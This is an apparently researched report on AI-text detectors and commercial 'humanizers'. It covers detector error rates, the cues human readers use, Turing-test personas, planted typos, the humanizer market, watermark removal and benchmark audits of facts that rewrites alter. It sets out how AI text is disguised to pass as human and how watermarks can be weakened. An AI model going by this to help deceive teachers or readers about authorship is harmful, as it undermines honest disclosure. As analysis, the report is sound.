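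- 0.7% for the detector trained without humanized text
- about 4% for GPTZero
- about 9% for the retrained detector
- about 14% for Binoculars

All of these rates are far below 61%, even under the worst assumption. However, the test came from a company that sells a detector, and a 9% error rate would still be serious for a school with many international students. Recent independent tests on essays that learners wrote without AI are hard to find.

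Non-native writers may now be at more risk of being wrongly flagged because of the tools they use than because of their own English. In the peer-review study, the false-positive rate depended on which chatbot had polished the text. GPTZero labelled 1.3% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI, but 9.2% of those polished by a Qwen model. Translation by a language model also led to false positives, while corrections like Grammarly's did not. Pangram acknowledges that version 3.3 is slightly more likely than its predecessor to flag human writing translated with Google Translate. A detector could therefore flag an essay that a student wrote in Spanish and then translated.

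## What readers notice

A teacher or editor who doesn't trust a detector has to judge a text by reading it. Readers rely on cues, which are features they take as signs that a person or an AI wrote the text. A cue is valid if it is more common in human writing than in AI writing, or the reverse. A planted misspelling can mislead a reader only if the reader notices it and believes such mistakes suggest a human writer.

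### Cues that misled readers before ChatGPT

Most people once drew the wrong conclusion from grammatical mistakes when judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments with 4,600 participants and language models from before ChatGPT. Participants read short self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites, and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. In the three main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers or giving them immediate feedback barely helped.

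The participants agreed with one another slightly more often than expected by chance, so they weren't answering at random. They seem to have relied on some of the same ineffective cues. The table compares the features that made participants suspect AI with the features that AI texts actually had. The percentages are changes in the odds.

| Feature of the text | Readers' judgement | Actual authorship |
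|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% more likely to be called AI | 23% more likely to be AI |
| Repetition | 8% more likely to be called AI | 47% more likely to be AI |
| Grammatical problems | 5% more likely to be called AI | 15% less likely to be AI |
| Long words or rare word pairs | More often called AI | More often human |
| First-person pronouns, family topics | More often called human | No clear difference |

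Readers who had used only nonsense and repetition could have reached an accuracy of about 59%.

A separate group of crowdworkers found grammatical problems in 19.6% of the human texts and 14.8% of the AI texts. In an even mixture, a text with such a problem would have had about a 57% chance of being human, so grammatical problems were weak evidence of human authorship. Participants were slightly inclined to treat them as a sign of AI instead, though some attributed errors to a poor AI and others to ordinary human fallibility. In 2022, deliberately adding grammatical errors would probably have made AI text look slightly less human to the average reader.

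Jakesch and colleagues then exploited the flawed cues. They trained classifiers to predict which texts readers would take for human, and used them to choose among AI-written self-descriptions. The classifiers correctly predicted individual judgements only about 58% of the time, but readers took 65.7% of the chosen texts for human, compared with 51.7% of the texts written by people. Jakesch and colleagues call this "more human than human". The procedure resembles detector-steered rewriting, except that a model of the reader replaces the detector. It doesn't require adding mistakes, since simply mentioning family can make a text seem more human.

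### Readers who often write with language models

Some people are far better at detecting AI text than Jakesch and colleagues' participants. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors…*, hired nine freelancers to judge magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words. Each human article had an AI-written counterpart with the same title and subtitle. Four of the freelancers rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also suspected about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than chance. The other five, who often used language models for tasks such as editing and copywriting, judged the same articles and caught 93% of the AI ones while wrongly suspecting 3% of the human ones.

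Those five went on to judge 300 articles in all, half of them AI-written, in five batches of 60. Nobody trained them or told them which answers were right. The table shows the share of AI articles correctly identified in each batch. The average for single readers comes from the five readers' individual results.

| AI articles | Majority of the five readers | Average single reader | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
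|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 79% | 100% | 77% | 87% |
| o1-pro, humanized | 100% | 74% | 90% | 47% | 23% |

By majority vote, the readers misjudged only one of the 300 articles and never labeled a human-written article as AI-generated. Because only 150 of the articles were human-written, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

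A teacher marking alone can't use a majority vote. On the humanized batch, the average reader caught 74% of the AI articles and wrongly suspected about 7% of the human ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written and humanized, a reader with those rates would catch 74 of them and suspect about 66 honest writers. Paying five readers to vote would cost $10 an essay at the study's rate of $2 per reader for each text.

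The humanizing in this experiment was unusually well informed. Russell and colleagues paid the five readers to list the clues they looked for, compiled these into a guidebook, and had o1-pro write articles meant to get past somebody using it. The readers cited vocabulary in 42% of their correct explanations for these articles, down from 57% for ordinary o1-pro articles. But the humanized articles kept other habits, such as putting titles like "Dr." before people's names much more often than the human ones did.

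Paraphrasing seems to have made typical AI vocabulary more noticeable. The readers mentioned it in 88% of their explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with about 70% for GPT-4o's unaltered ones. Perhaps the second pass through a model added more of the words that models tend to use.

### What the experienced readers looked for

Across all their explanations, the five readers most often mentioned these features:

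- **Vocabulary (53%).** They knew particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial".
- **Sentence structure (36%).** They noticed repeated constructions and a fondness for listing exactly three things.
- **Grammar and punctuation (25%).** They expected AI text to be nearly faultless and human text to contain small errors.
- **Originality (24%).** AI articles struck them as safe and short of surprises or humour.
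- **Quotations (22%).** In AI articles, every expert seemed to speak in the same formal voice as the article itself.

No reader used all of these clues equally, which helps explain why the vote worked so well. Only one reader noticed the names in AI articles, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone named Emily or Sarah.

The less experienced readers drew the wrong conclusions from some of the same features. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, suspected any neutral tone, and believed that people write more grammatically than models do. A planted grammatical error may therefore suggest a human writer to an experienced reader but a machine to an inexperienced one.

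Informality misled one of the experienced readers, who caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of o1-pro's and none of the humanized ones. o1-pro used many contractions and colloquial phrases, and the reader took slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer. The reader had done well on the second and third batches without mentioning formality in any explanation, but mentioned it in 83% of explanations for the humanized batch.

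The study had a small sample of five people, four of whom Russell and colleagues recruited because they resembled an early top scorer. The articles came from professional publications, where editors remove most mistakes, so the results may not apply to student essays. The models date from 2024, and nobody tested planted misspellings separately.

Most readers are not looking for AI. In an article published by the University of Michigan, researchers describe showing people everyday messages, some labelled with who or what had written them. People who knew that a message was AI-written called its sender lazy or insincere. Those who were told nothing formed impressions as favourable as those of people who believed that a person had written it. The recipient of an ordinary email may therefore not suspect AI even without an added typing error.

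### Personas in the Turing test

A Turing test puts the reader in a different position, because the judge knows that one of two correspondents is a machine and can ask questions. Jones and Bergen ran such a test for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) and first released the results in 2025. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program simultaneously on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was the person. The 284 participants, who were undergraduates and paid online volunteers, completed 1,023 games. The table shows how often judges mistook the program for the human.

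| Program | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | Not applicable | 23% |

Judges took GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human 73% of the time. A score of 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart.

The persona was a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Models without a persona also had instructions to convince the judge they were human, along with recent news and details of the game, so the difference between 73% and 36% comes from the persona, but it isn't clear which part. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen attributes the models' success to human-like mistakes. That is plausible, but Jones and Bergen didn't test the same persona with and without mistakes.

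The judges' reasons give some support to Bergen's view. The largest group, 27%, concerned linguistic style, including remarks that a correspondent had made a typo. However, judges were most often right when they cited how a correspondent handled questions or took a lack of knowledge as a sign of a human. Others relied on an outdated, or at least incomplete, picture of AI. Some thought ELIZA was human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

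Jones and Bergen argue that a program can beat a real person because judges compare both with their own idea of how people and machines write. The human players also weren't told to play an introverted 19-year-old, and might have done better if they had been. Personas have worked much less well against detection software. In the 2025 evasion contest, they came last among the disguises Creo and colleagues used.

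More time helped the judges little, if at all. When Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59% of the time. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 73%, which was for GPT-4.5. Llama is a better comparison because the model, persona and recruitment platform stayed the same. Its rate fell from 65% to 56%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

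### Why a chat differs from an essay

A persona might not hide an AI-written essay equally well. Each message in Jones and Bergen's test was limited to 300 characters, and a typical five-minute conversation contained eight messages, about half of them from the judge, so the judge saw at most around 1,200 characters from each correspondent, or roughly 200 words, and usually fewer. Russell and colleagues' readers could look for a formulaic conclusion, identical-sounding quotations or repeated lists of three, most of which wouldn't fit in a few lines of chat.

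Slang and typing errors are also normal in a chat between strangers, but in an essay they may look odd or lower the grade. However, an essay's reader can't ask questions or compare the text with a human answer to the same question.

This may explain a conflict between the two studies. Experience with language models greatly affected how well Russell and colleagues' readers did, but neither knowledge of the models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy in Jones and Bergen's test. Someone who has edited hundreds of AI drafts learns how models build an article, but that knowledge helps little with a ten-word message. The studies also measured different kinds of experience, writing with a model in the first and chatting with one in the second.

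### Colloquial language in Finland

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the three-party test in Finnish in May 2026. They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail because written Finnish differs a lot from colloquial Finnish and models have less Finnish in their training data. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

The judges performed close to chance, but 36 games are too few to show that they had no ability at all. On Segersven and Henttonen's scale, which runs from −1 (all wrong) to 1 (all right), they scored 0.03, with a margin of error of roughly a third of a point in either direction. Their true success rate could therefore be as high as two in three.

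Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to propose instructions for its own persona. These included several of the deliberate flaws described earlier, such as unfinished sentences, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency. A current model can evidently identify which flaws people associate with human writing. This is some evidence of progress, since Jones and Bergen's models had done poorly without a persona, but planning a persona when asked is also easier than inventing one in the middle of a conversation.

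The judges gave a reason for every verdict, and these reasons show which cues failed. In 23 cases they cited colloquial language, always as a sign of a human. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In one example, a judge picked the answer with a missing comma and a casual verb form as the human one, but the model had written it. A person had written the other answer, which recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18.

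Judges did better when they looked at memories, tastes and feelings. They also did better when they looked at the known abilities and limits of language models, though this advantage fell just short of statistical significance. Judges who at some point considered memories, tastes and feelings were nevertheless less confident in their final verdict.

The study design helped the model by giving it the length of the human answer. The model matched that length, so judges couldn't use it as a cue. Someone submitting a disguised essay would have no human answer to match, but would normally have a word limit.

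Other recent tests have mixed results. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) placed 17 people and 19 models in group discussions and found that people still sometimes mistook models for humans. In a game with over 1.5 million players, summarised in *Who are you?* (2026), players identified their partner correctly in 68% of two-minute chats, but in only 60% of those with a bot. Each chat in that game had a single partner, so a player who assumed every partner was human would have done badly with bots and well with people.

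### What a typing error does to an impression

Turing tests mix typing errors with slang, personality and everything else in a conversation, but a few experiments have tested the errors on their own. In *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot* (Westerman, Cross and Lindmark, 2018), people questioned a supposed chatbot that a researcher was secretly operating. Typos in the answers made the respondent seem less human.

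Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, suggest that the effect of a typo depends on whether it is corrected. In one of their experiments, 518 people chatted with a simple program that posed as an agent collecting information. The program made no typos, made two and left them, or made two and corrected each in a new message. Participants then rated how human the agent seemed, from 1 to 7.

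| Agent | Average humanness rating |
|---|---|
| No typos | 3.45 |
| Typos, not corrected | 3.50 |
| Typos, corrected | 4.07 |

The uncorrected typos had almost no effect. Bluvstein and colleagues think corrections matter because they show that somebody is monitoring the conversation and cares about the impression they make. Inattention may also partly explain this, since 38% of the people who saw uncorrected typos failed to identify them afterwards. But excluding everyone who failed this check didn't change the overall pattern.

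A finished essay or email normally contains only uncorrected errors, so these results offer little support for planting typos there. Readers can see corrections in a live chat, and a teacher can see them by replaying a document's version history. That may be one reason autotypers fake corrections as well as mistakes.

Even a corrected typo has a limited effect. When Bluvstein and colleagues told people that the agent was a chatbot, the correction raised its rating from 2.53 to 3.25, still below the middle of the scale. When they did not say whether the agent was a chatbot, the rating rose from 3.14 to 4.97, but those participants only watched a few greeting messages. The gain was smaller in the experiments with live conversation, where people had more evidence to judge by.

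Bluvstein and colleagues cite several older studies in which readers of emails or essays rated people who made spelling and grammatical errors as less competent and less trustworthy. In their own chat experiments, however, a corrected typo didn't seem to hurt impressions of the agent's general competence, and in some experiments it made the agent appear more helpful. The typos were slips anybody might make in a hurry, such as "esle" for "else". Readers would probably be less forgiving of a wrong fact or a muddled argument.

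Nearly all of this evidence predates the spread of AI-written text, and attitudes may have changed. Nicole Ellison, a professor at the University of Michigan, found in earlier research that people saw typos in dating profiles as a sign of poor education or indifference. According to Hindi (2026), Ellison now thinks a typo may suggest that somebody took the time to write the message. This is an expert's impression, not an experimental result. It is hard to find a recent experiment in which readers see an essay with added typing errors and judge both who wrote it and how good the writer is.

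### Writers who roughen their own prose

Some people who write everything themselves now add flaws to avoid being suspected of using AI. *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn't Use AI*, To Vima's reprint of a Wall Street Journal story from May 2026, quotes Sarah Suzuki Harvard, a copywriter who adds very casual phrases and strings of exclamation marks and finds doing so "icky". The Reuters Institute reports that writers also put deliberate typos or mannerisms into articles, emails and cover letters.

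Other people in the To Vima story do much the same to text that a chatbot helped to write. One removes the long dashes and leaves accidental typos in. Another, the co-founder of an AI company, replaces each long dash with two short ones so that it looks typed by hand. A reader would see the same features in their disguised AI text as in the work of people trying to prove that they wrote without AI.

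Software can now make these changes too. *Sinceerly uses AI to make your AI-generated emails seem more human* (Gupta, 2026) describes a browser extension that inserts errors into AI-written email. Self-correction is more persuasive than inserted errors, and it is also easy to automate. *Beyond Words* (2025) describes a chatbot that edits its own messages as it types.

Typos used to be a sign of human writing only because models rarely produced them unprompted. Models could always make typos on request, so the cue began to fail as soon as people had a reason to ask for them. The invented figures below illustrate this for a reader who sees equal numbers of human and AI texts.

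| Situation | Human texts with a typo | AI texts with a typo | Chance that a text with a typo is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fakes typos | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Some AI users add them | 40% | 35% | 53% |
| Most AI users add them | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Honest writers add them too | 70% | 60% | 54% |

The chance is the human share of all texts with a typo, so in the first row it is 40/(40 + 5). In the third row, a typo has become evidence of AI. Colloquial Finnish reversed in a similar way, and a reader would have done better to pick the less casual answer. In the last row, honest writers respond by adding mistakes of their own. This roughly restores the balance, but a typo is now almost no evidence either way, and most texts of both kinds contain one.

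Some readers have already adjusted to this tactic. Andy O'Bryan, who co-founded a group for entrepreneurs interested in AI, told the newspaper that a single mistake in an otherwise perfect paragraph sticks out "like a sore thumb". Readers like him notice the mismatch between the error and the prose around it, so someone trying to fool him would have to make the whole paragraph less polished.

Signs of AI writing are also becoming less reliable. Readers can look for words that models overuse, but people can tell a model to avoid those words, and human writers may pick them up. When readers in Russell and colleagues' study mistook human writing for AI writing, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the article contained words such as "delve". Ivan Jackson, who founded a company that sells a humanizer, claims in the Journal story that detectors increasingly flag text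 rewritten by people because people unconsciously copy AI's style. Jackson has a commercial interest in that claim, and the story gives no figures for it.

Knowledge of a particular person or activity is harder to fake than a casual style. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers often preferred a model's imitation of a person to the person's real answers, while seven acquaintances picked the real answers most often. Twelve judges are far too few to settle the matter, but a teacher who has read a student's earlier work is more like an acquaintance than a stranger, and may notice that an essay sounds human but not like the student.

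## How humanizers are sold, who uses them and what buyers get

A typical humanizer is a website where the customer pastes in a text, picks a tone and copies the rewritten version. Turnitin, which sells detection, calls these programs "AI bypassers" and defines them as tools for evading AI-text detectors. Microsoft's *The role of undetectable AI humanizers* instead presents them as a way to make AI-assisted writing sound more natural, but acknowledges that they also make it harder to tell how a text was produced.

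### What the companies offer

StealthGPT openly advertises its product as a way to evade detection. Announcements on its blog, beside Gherman's *Is Pangram AI Detector Accurate?* (2026), promote "the most undetectable AI writing engine ever created". Customers can choose a light mode, which removes long dashes and stock phrases, or a full rewrite meant to get past detectors. The company also offers an autotyper and a score that estimates how Turnitin would rate the text.

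Some of these features are clearly for students, who can share an account with classmates, choose a "High School" or "Ph.D." tone and earn points towards gift cards by logging in every day. Others are for businesses. A plugin for WordPress, the software behind many websites, puts humanized articles straight into a draft post, and enterprise customers can process 20,000 words at a time.

The large writing assistants are more cautious. Shimabukuro compares several products in a 2026 article written with ChatGPT's help, so its details are less certain than a seller's own price list. According to the article, QuillBot's free humanizer handles up to 125 words, and the company urges users to follow their institution's rules. Grammarly says its humanizer is not intended to bypass detectors. Undetectable AI, a specialist service, starts at $9.99 a month for 10,000 words, or about $1.50 for a 1,500-word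 essay. It also lets other businesses sell its humanizer under their own brands, so rival websites may run the same program.

A humanizer can also be a free set of instructions, like Chen's file for Claude Code. Jie Ding, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Minnesota, adapted an earlier humanizer for scientific papers and grant proposals and released it in June 2026 as Academic Humanizer. Its page first advertised it as a way to remove signs of AI, but the description changed to improving clarity and voice after the journal Nature asked about this. Pangram's chief executive told Nature that the company's detector had caught most of the rewritten text in initial tests.

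Shimabukuro also cites a survey of 55 humanizer websites with very similar sales pitches. The sites offered free or cheap access and natural prose, and many stated or implied that customers could beat detectors. Many of the smaller sites reveal little about who runs them or how long they keep the text people paste in, which could be a serious problem for someone who uploads an unpublished paper or a client's document.

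### Companies that sell both detection and humanizing

A June 2026 New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era*, found that some companies sell both detection and ways to evade it. Grammarly offers professors its Authorship tool, but the same app lets students generate text, humanize it and replace phrases that might set off a detector.

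Detectors are a substantial market. Some colleges spend tens of thousands of dollars a year on them, according to Tech Brew. Detectors can also bring in customers for humanizers. A student who runs an essay through a free scan and gets a high AI score has a reason to pay for a rewrite, even if the score is wrong.

If the company that sells a humanizer also scans the rewritten text and labels it human, that is weak evidence that a teacher's detector will do the same. The company can adjust its humanizer until the output passes its own detector, and Zheng and colleagues found that text tuned to one detector doesn't always get past another.

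Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Superhuman, the company that makes Grammarly, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end". She urged teachers to accept that most future writing will combine AI with human judgement. George Cusack, who directs academic AI initiatives at Carleton College, is more troubled by apps that companies market as help than by apps that openly advertise cheating.

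### Promotion on social media

The Times found tutorials for humanizers and autotypers across TikTok and YouTube, aimed at high school and college students. Only some carried an advertising label. In one video, the influencer Carter Smith, who has 6.5 million TikTok followers, showed how an app called Grubby AI could make a ChatGPT essay seem naturally written by a person. The video had no advertising label, although Smith had previously identified himself as a paid partner of Grubby AI. Neither Smith nor the app's makers answered the newspaper's interview requests.

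Some sellers are very small. A video for an app called Typeflo told students they could watch YouTube and eat a sandwich while the app produced their essays. Its registered owner was a medical school professor, who said his teenage son had developed and marketed it. The app and its social media accounts disappeared after the newspaper got in touch.

Larger companies have benefited from similar promotion. A TikTok account with more than a dozen videos about Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, showed the browser completing a five-page lab report for a student who didn't feel like writing one. Perplexity told the Times that it had cut ties with an advertising agency that had "taken liberties" to attract attention.

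These cases show how students hear about the tools, but not how many buy them. The Star cites surveys in which about two-thirds of American students use AI regularly for schoolwork, and a large study in which about 9% admitted outright cheating. Humanizer users could be in either group, since a student might humanize text that a teacher let them write with AI.

### Who uses humanizers and why

Reliable counts of users are hard to find. *AI Content Detector Traffic Rankings* (2025) estimates website visits for October 2025:

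| Website | Main product | Estimated visits | Change from September |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGPT | Detector | 28.9 million | +25% |
| GPTZero | Detector | 16.9 million | +30% |
| Walter AI | Humanizer | 1.2 million | +25% |
| GPTinf | Humanizer | 1.0 million | −11% |
| BypassGPT | Humanizer | 1.0 million | +20% |

The two detectors had about 14 times as many visits as the three humanizers combined. The ranking is of detectors and may omit many humanizers, so detection may not be 14 times as popular. ZeroGPT also sells a humanizer, and some of its visitors may have come for that. One person can also make many visits in a month without buying anything.

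Sellers' own user totals are also weak evidence of how many people use humanizers. Undetectable AI announced more than two million active users in September 2023, but there seems to be no independent audit of the figure. QuillBot's parent company reports over 30 million monthly users for the whole platform, most of whom may want only a grammar check or a paraphrase.

People use humanizers to hide AI use, the motive the tutorials appeal to most openly, but also because they fear false accusations. The Times reports that even honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for premium tools, because detectors sometimes flag their work. *AI humanizers and the crisis of information integrity* (Giray, 2026) attributes much of the demand to pressure to publish and to arbitrary limits on the percentage of AI text. A student or researcher may humanize a text just to get under such a limit.

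Using a humanizer to guard against a false accusation can backfire. Saha, Juneja and colleagues found in their peer-review study that humanizing a polished human draft can make GPTZero far more likely to flag it. An honest writer who used a humanizer would also find it harder to explain the document's history to a suspicious teacher.

Some researchers use humanizers to polish English that isn't their first language. Misha Teplitskiy of the University of Michigan told Nature that the tools could help these researchers compete with native speakers. Francisco Maria Calisto, a researcher at the University of Lisbon, uses Academic Humanizer mainly for emails and code documentation. A grammar checker might give such users much of the same benefit with less risk, because ordinary grammar corrections did not cause false positives in the peer-review study.

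Marketers want text that search engines won't penalise and readers won't dismiss. An article on CUNY Pressbooks, a publishing platform of the City University of New York, lists search engines, social platforms and companies' brand teams among detector users. The article also links to a humanizer's sales page, so it is better evidence of how humanizers are marketed than of what search engines do.

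Apparently no one has published a survey of customers on why they buy humanizers. Maxwell, whose company sells AI tools to students, estimates that cheating makes up about 10% of students' AI use. The share could be much higher among humanizer customers.

### Can humanizers remove watermarks?

StealthGPT claims that Claude and Gemini put an invisible watermark in everything they write and that its rewriting removes the mark automatically. The claim about watermarking is broadly right. Google DeepMind (2024) added watermarks to text in the Gemini app and website in May 2024. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply corrects an earlier denial and confirms that text generated through the API is watermarked too.

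Anthropic adopted a version of Google's watermarking method in 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists watermarking for models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, but for six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes settings such as the temperature.

"Everything" also overstates how much text carries a usable signal, because predictable passages hold little of any such watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) lists factual statements, computer code and lightly corrected human writing as examples.

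Whether a humanizer removes the watermark depends on how much of the text it changes. According to Anthropic, light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but replacing every word will. The watermark depends on each word together with a few words before it, so changing one word can also weaken the watermark in the unchanged words that follow.

Suppose the pattern depended on each word and the four before it. If a humanizer had an 80% chance of keeping each word, independently of the others, about a third of the five-word sequences would survive (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the chance were 50%, about 3% would survive. Real rewrites tend to leave some phrases whole, so more of the signal would probably remain, and even a weak signal can add up over a long document.

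StealthGPT's claim is therefore plausible for a thorough rewrite of a short text. In an experiment by Masrour and colleagues, paraphrasing made Google's watermark almost undetectable in short texts. But StealthGPT also promises that "the words stay yours", and a rewrite that keeps more of the original words is likely to keep more of the watermark.

Customers have no easy way to check for the watermark, because reading it requires Anthropic's secret key. Anthropic offers detection only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, and to selected businesses that need to check their own text. StealthGPT advertises a "Claude Watermark Detector", but it couldn't read the watermark without the key or access to Anthropic's service.

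The company also advertises a remover for ChatGPT's watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI's watermarking mainly covered images and audio. Customers might then have been paying to remove a watermark that ChatGPT's text didn't contain.

Watermarks may give honest writers another reason to buy a humanizer. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even if a person wrote the original. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

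### Why rankings mislead

Many people who rank humanizers have a financial interest in the result. StealthGPT, for example, runs an affiliate programme. Reviewers in such programmes typically earn money when readers buy, whether or not the product works. Promotion can also appear at a university's web address, as the article on CUNY Pressbooks does, and a reader might easily mistake its ranking for the university's own research.

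Companies also run their own tests. Gherman evaluates the detector Pangram for a company whose customers want to evade it, while Pangram publishes examples of humanizers making good sentences worse. Either company may be right, but each chooses which texts and products it tests.

Even an honest test quickly becomes outdated. For example, Pangram's results on Undetectable AI's output differed greatly between the peer-review and Notre Dame studies. An advertisement claiming that a product "beats Pangram" means little without the test date, the versions of the humanizer and detector, and the kind of text. The results of small trials vary too. Tech & Learning's *AI Humanizers* tested several tools and found that one left a detector's score at 100%, while another lowered it to 66%.

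Public benchmarks should solve some of these problems because they run every product on the same texts. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) describes two, the AI Humanizer Benchmark and HumanizerBench, which each month test 11 to 14 products on 5 to 7 commercial detectors. Both publish the rewritten texts, so outsiders can check the results. It is unclear who runs the benchmarks, because the paper credits each one only by its own name.

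A third project with a confusingly similar name, AI Humanizer Benchmarks' *Best AI Humanizer*, calls itself independent but doesn't name the person or company behind it. In September 2026 it ranked GPTHuman first of seven products, with 88.28 points out of 100. Evading detectors counts for 42% of the score, preserving meaning for 32%, readability for 16% and consistency for 10%.

The ranking depends heavily on those weights. GPTHuman scored 94% for evasion and 77% for meaning, while the runner-up, Undetectable AI, scored 82% and 87%. If meaning counted for 70% and the other three measures for 10% each, Undetectable AI would lead by 85.3 points to 82.0. A customer who needs the text to keep its meaning could reasonably prefer this ranking.

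Benchmarks also give conflicting results for the same products. Undetectable AI scored 82% for evasion in September, but in the October results of the AI Humanizer Benchmark, seven detectors gave its rewrites an average human probability of 13%, the lowest of 11 products. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the texts and detectors may have differed. Still, a buyer who saw only one of them would get a misleading impression of the product.

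### An audit of changed facts

Most benchmarks compare a rewrite with the original as a whole to measure whether it keeps the meaning, so a rewrite can score well even if it changes a price or drops a name. Wang, Zhu and Chen therefore checked individual details in the October results of the AI Humanizer Benchmark, which included 33 AI-written texts and 363 rewrites by 11 commercial humanizers. The texts were essays, blog posts, marketing copy, business emails, discussion posts and news articles.

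Their program extracted three kinds of detail from each original and looked for them in the rewrite:

- **Numbers and dates.** The value had to stay the same, so "$1.9 billion" could become "$1,900 million".
- **Names of people and organisations.** A surname or a standard acronym was enough.
- **Passages of at least three words in quotation marks.** These had to reappear word for word, apart from capitals and punctuation.

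Twenty of the 33 texts contained at least one such detail. Each humanizer altered or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts. In September, with different texts, the range was 19% to 50%. The next table combines the October results for all 11 products and shows how much they varied.

| Detail | Altered or missing, all 11 products | Best product | Worst product |
|---|---|---|---|
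| Numbers and dates | 12% (75 of 616) | 4% | 23% |
| Names | 14% (36 of 253) | 0% | 35% |
| Quoted passages | 90% (148 of 165) | 73% | 100% |

The figure for quotations is less alarming than it looks, because the sample was small and most of it wasn't reported speech. The 20 texts contained only 15 quoted passages, and every product rewrote the same ones. Six were statements by named people in two news articles. The other nine included sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion and the term "discretionary time off". Rewording a sample line does little harm compared with misquoting a named person.

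Even with quotations excluded, the products altered at least one number or name in 11% to 58% of the texts, and ten of the 11 did so in more than 20%. Anyone who humanizes a news article or a job application should therefore expect to recheck every fact, which removes much of the convenience.

Twenty texts are too few to rank the products. The worst result, 13 texts out of 20, fits a true rate from 43% to 82%, and the best, 7 out of 20, fits a rate from 18% to 57%. These ranges overlap, so chance might explain much of the difference between products. Benchmarks can also disagree about how well a product preserves the original content. HIX Bypass altered numbers or names in the fewest texts here, but scored lowest for meaning among the seven products in the September ranking that GPTHuman won.

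The checking program sometimes reports changes that aren't real and misses ones that are. Wang, Zhu and Chen had OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, review 20 pairs of texts, and it agreed with 26 of the program's 31 reported changes. Two of the five disputed cases were exact conversions, such as "two decades" becoming "twenty years", which the program's rules counted as changes. If 16% of reports are wrong and each altered text contains one report, a rate of 50% would fall to 42%. An earlier check gave better results, but the AI assistant that did it had also written the program. No people took part in either check.

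The program also misses some changes in meaning. One rewrite changed advice to rest for two to three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, but the program counted the number as preserved because a 2 appeared elsewhere in the text. It would probably also miss the change in one of Pangram's examples, because the names and numbers stay the same. In the original, Mr. X was found injured after an altercation "involving a youth". The humanized version says he had an altercation with a youngster, which makes him a participant.

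### Do the better evaders change more facts?

Wang, Zhu and Chen tested whether humanizers that evade detectors better also damage more facts, since more aggressive rewriting might do both. They compared the share of details each product preserved with the average probability of being human-written that the seven commercial detectors gave its rewrites. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

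The result was −0.46, which suggests that products that were better at evading detection preserved less. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.65 to 0.08, so the data are also consistent with no relationship. With only 11 products, the analysis could easily miss a moderate trade-off.

The two products that evaded detectors least still altered details in 55% and 45% of the texts. Detectors rated their output, on average, less than 20% likely to be human-written. Their customers often got a less accurate text, and it usually still looked AI-written.

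Wang, Zhu and Chen also tested a free humanizer, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They ran it on AI-written versions of 92 US government agency passages that are full of names and figures. The humanizer's instructions are to keep every fact and quotation unchanged. It lost at most 2.8% of the numbers and 1.1% of the names, but it reworded 67% to 78% of the quotations. Most of them in this test were statements by named people.

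The open model preserved numbers and names better than the commercial products did, but this doesn't prove that it is more faithful, because they rewrote different texts. It also changed most quotations despite explicit instructions to leave them alone, so a seller's promise to preserve meaning doesn't guarantee that quotations will stay intact.

### How detectors did on the government passages

Wang, Zhu and Chen also used the government passages to compare detectors, since each had a human original, an AI version and humanized versions with the same content. They tested four familiar detectors and Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers and gives each a probability. They didn't train Jev for the task and asked it a single question about who had produced the text. The shares in the table use thresholds that flagged 5% of the human passages.

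| Detector | AUROC: AI version | AUROC: humanized | Flagged: AI version | Flagged: humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 | 73% | 57% |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 | 4% | 5% |
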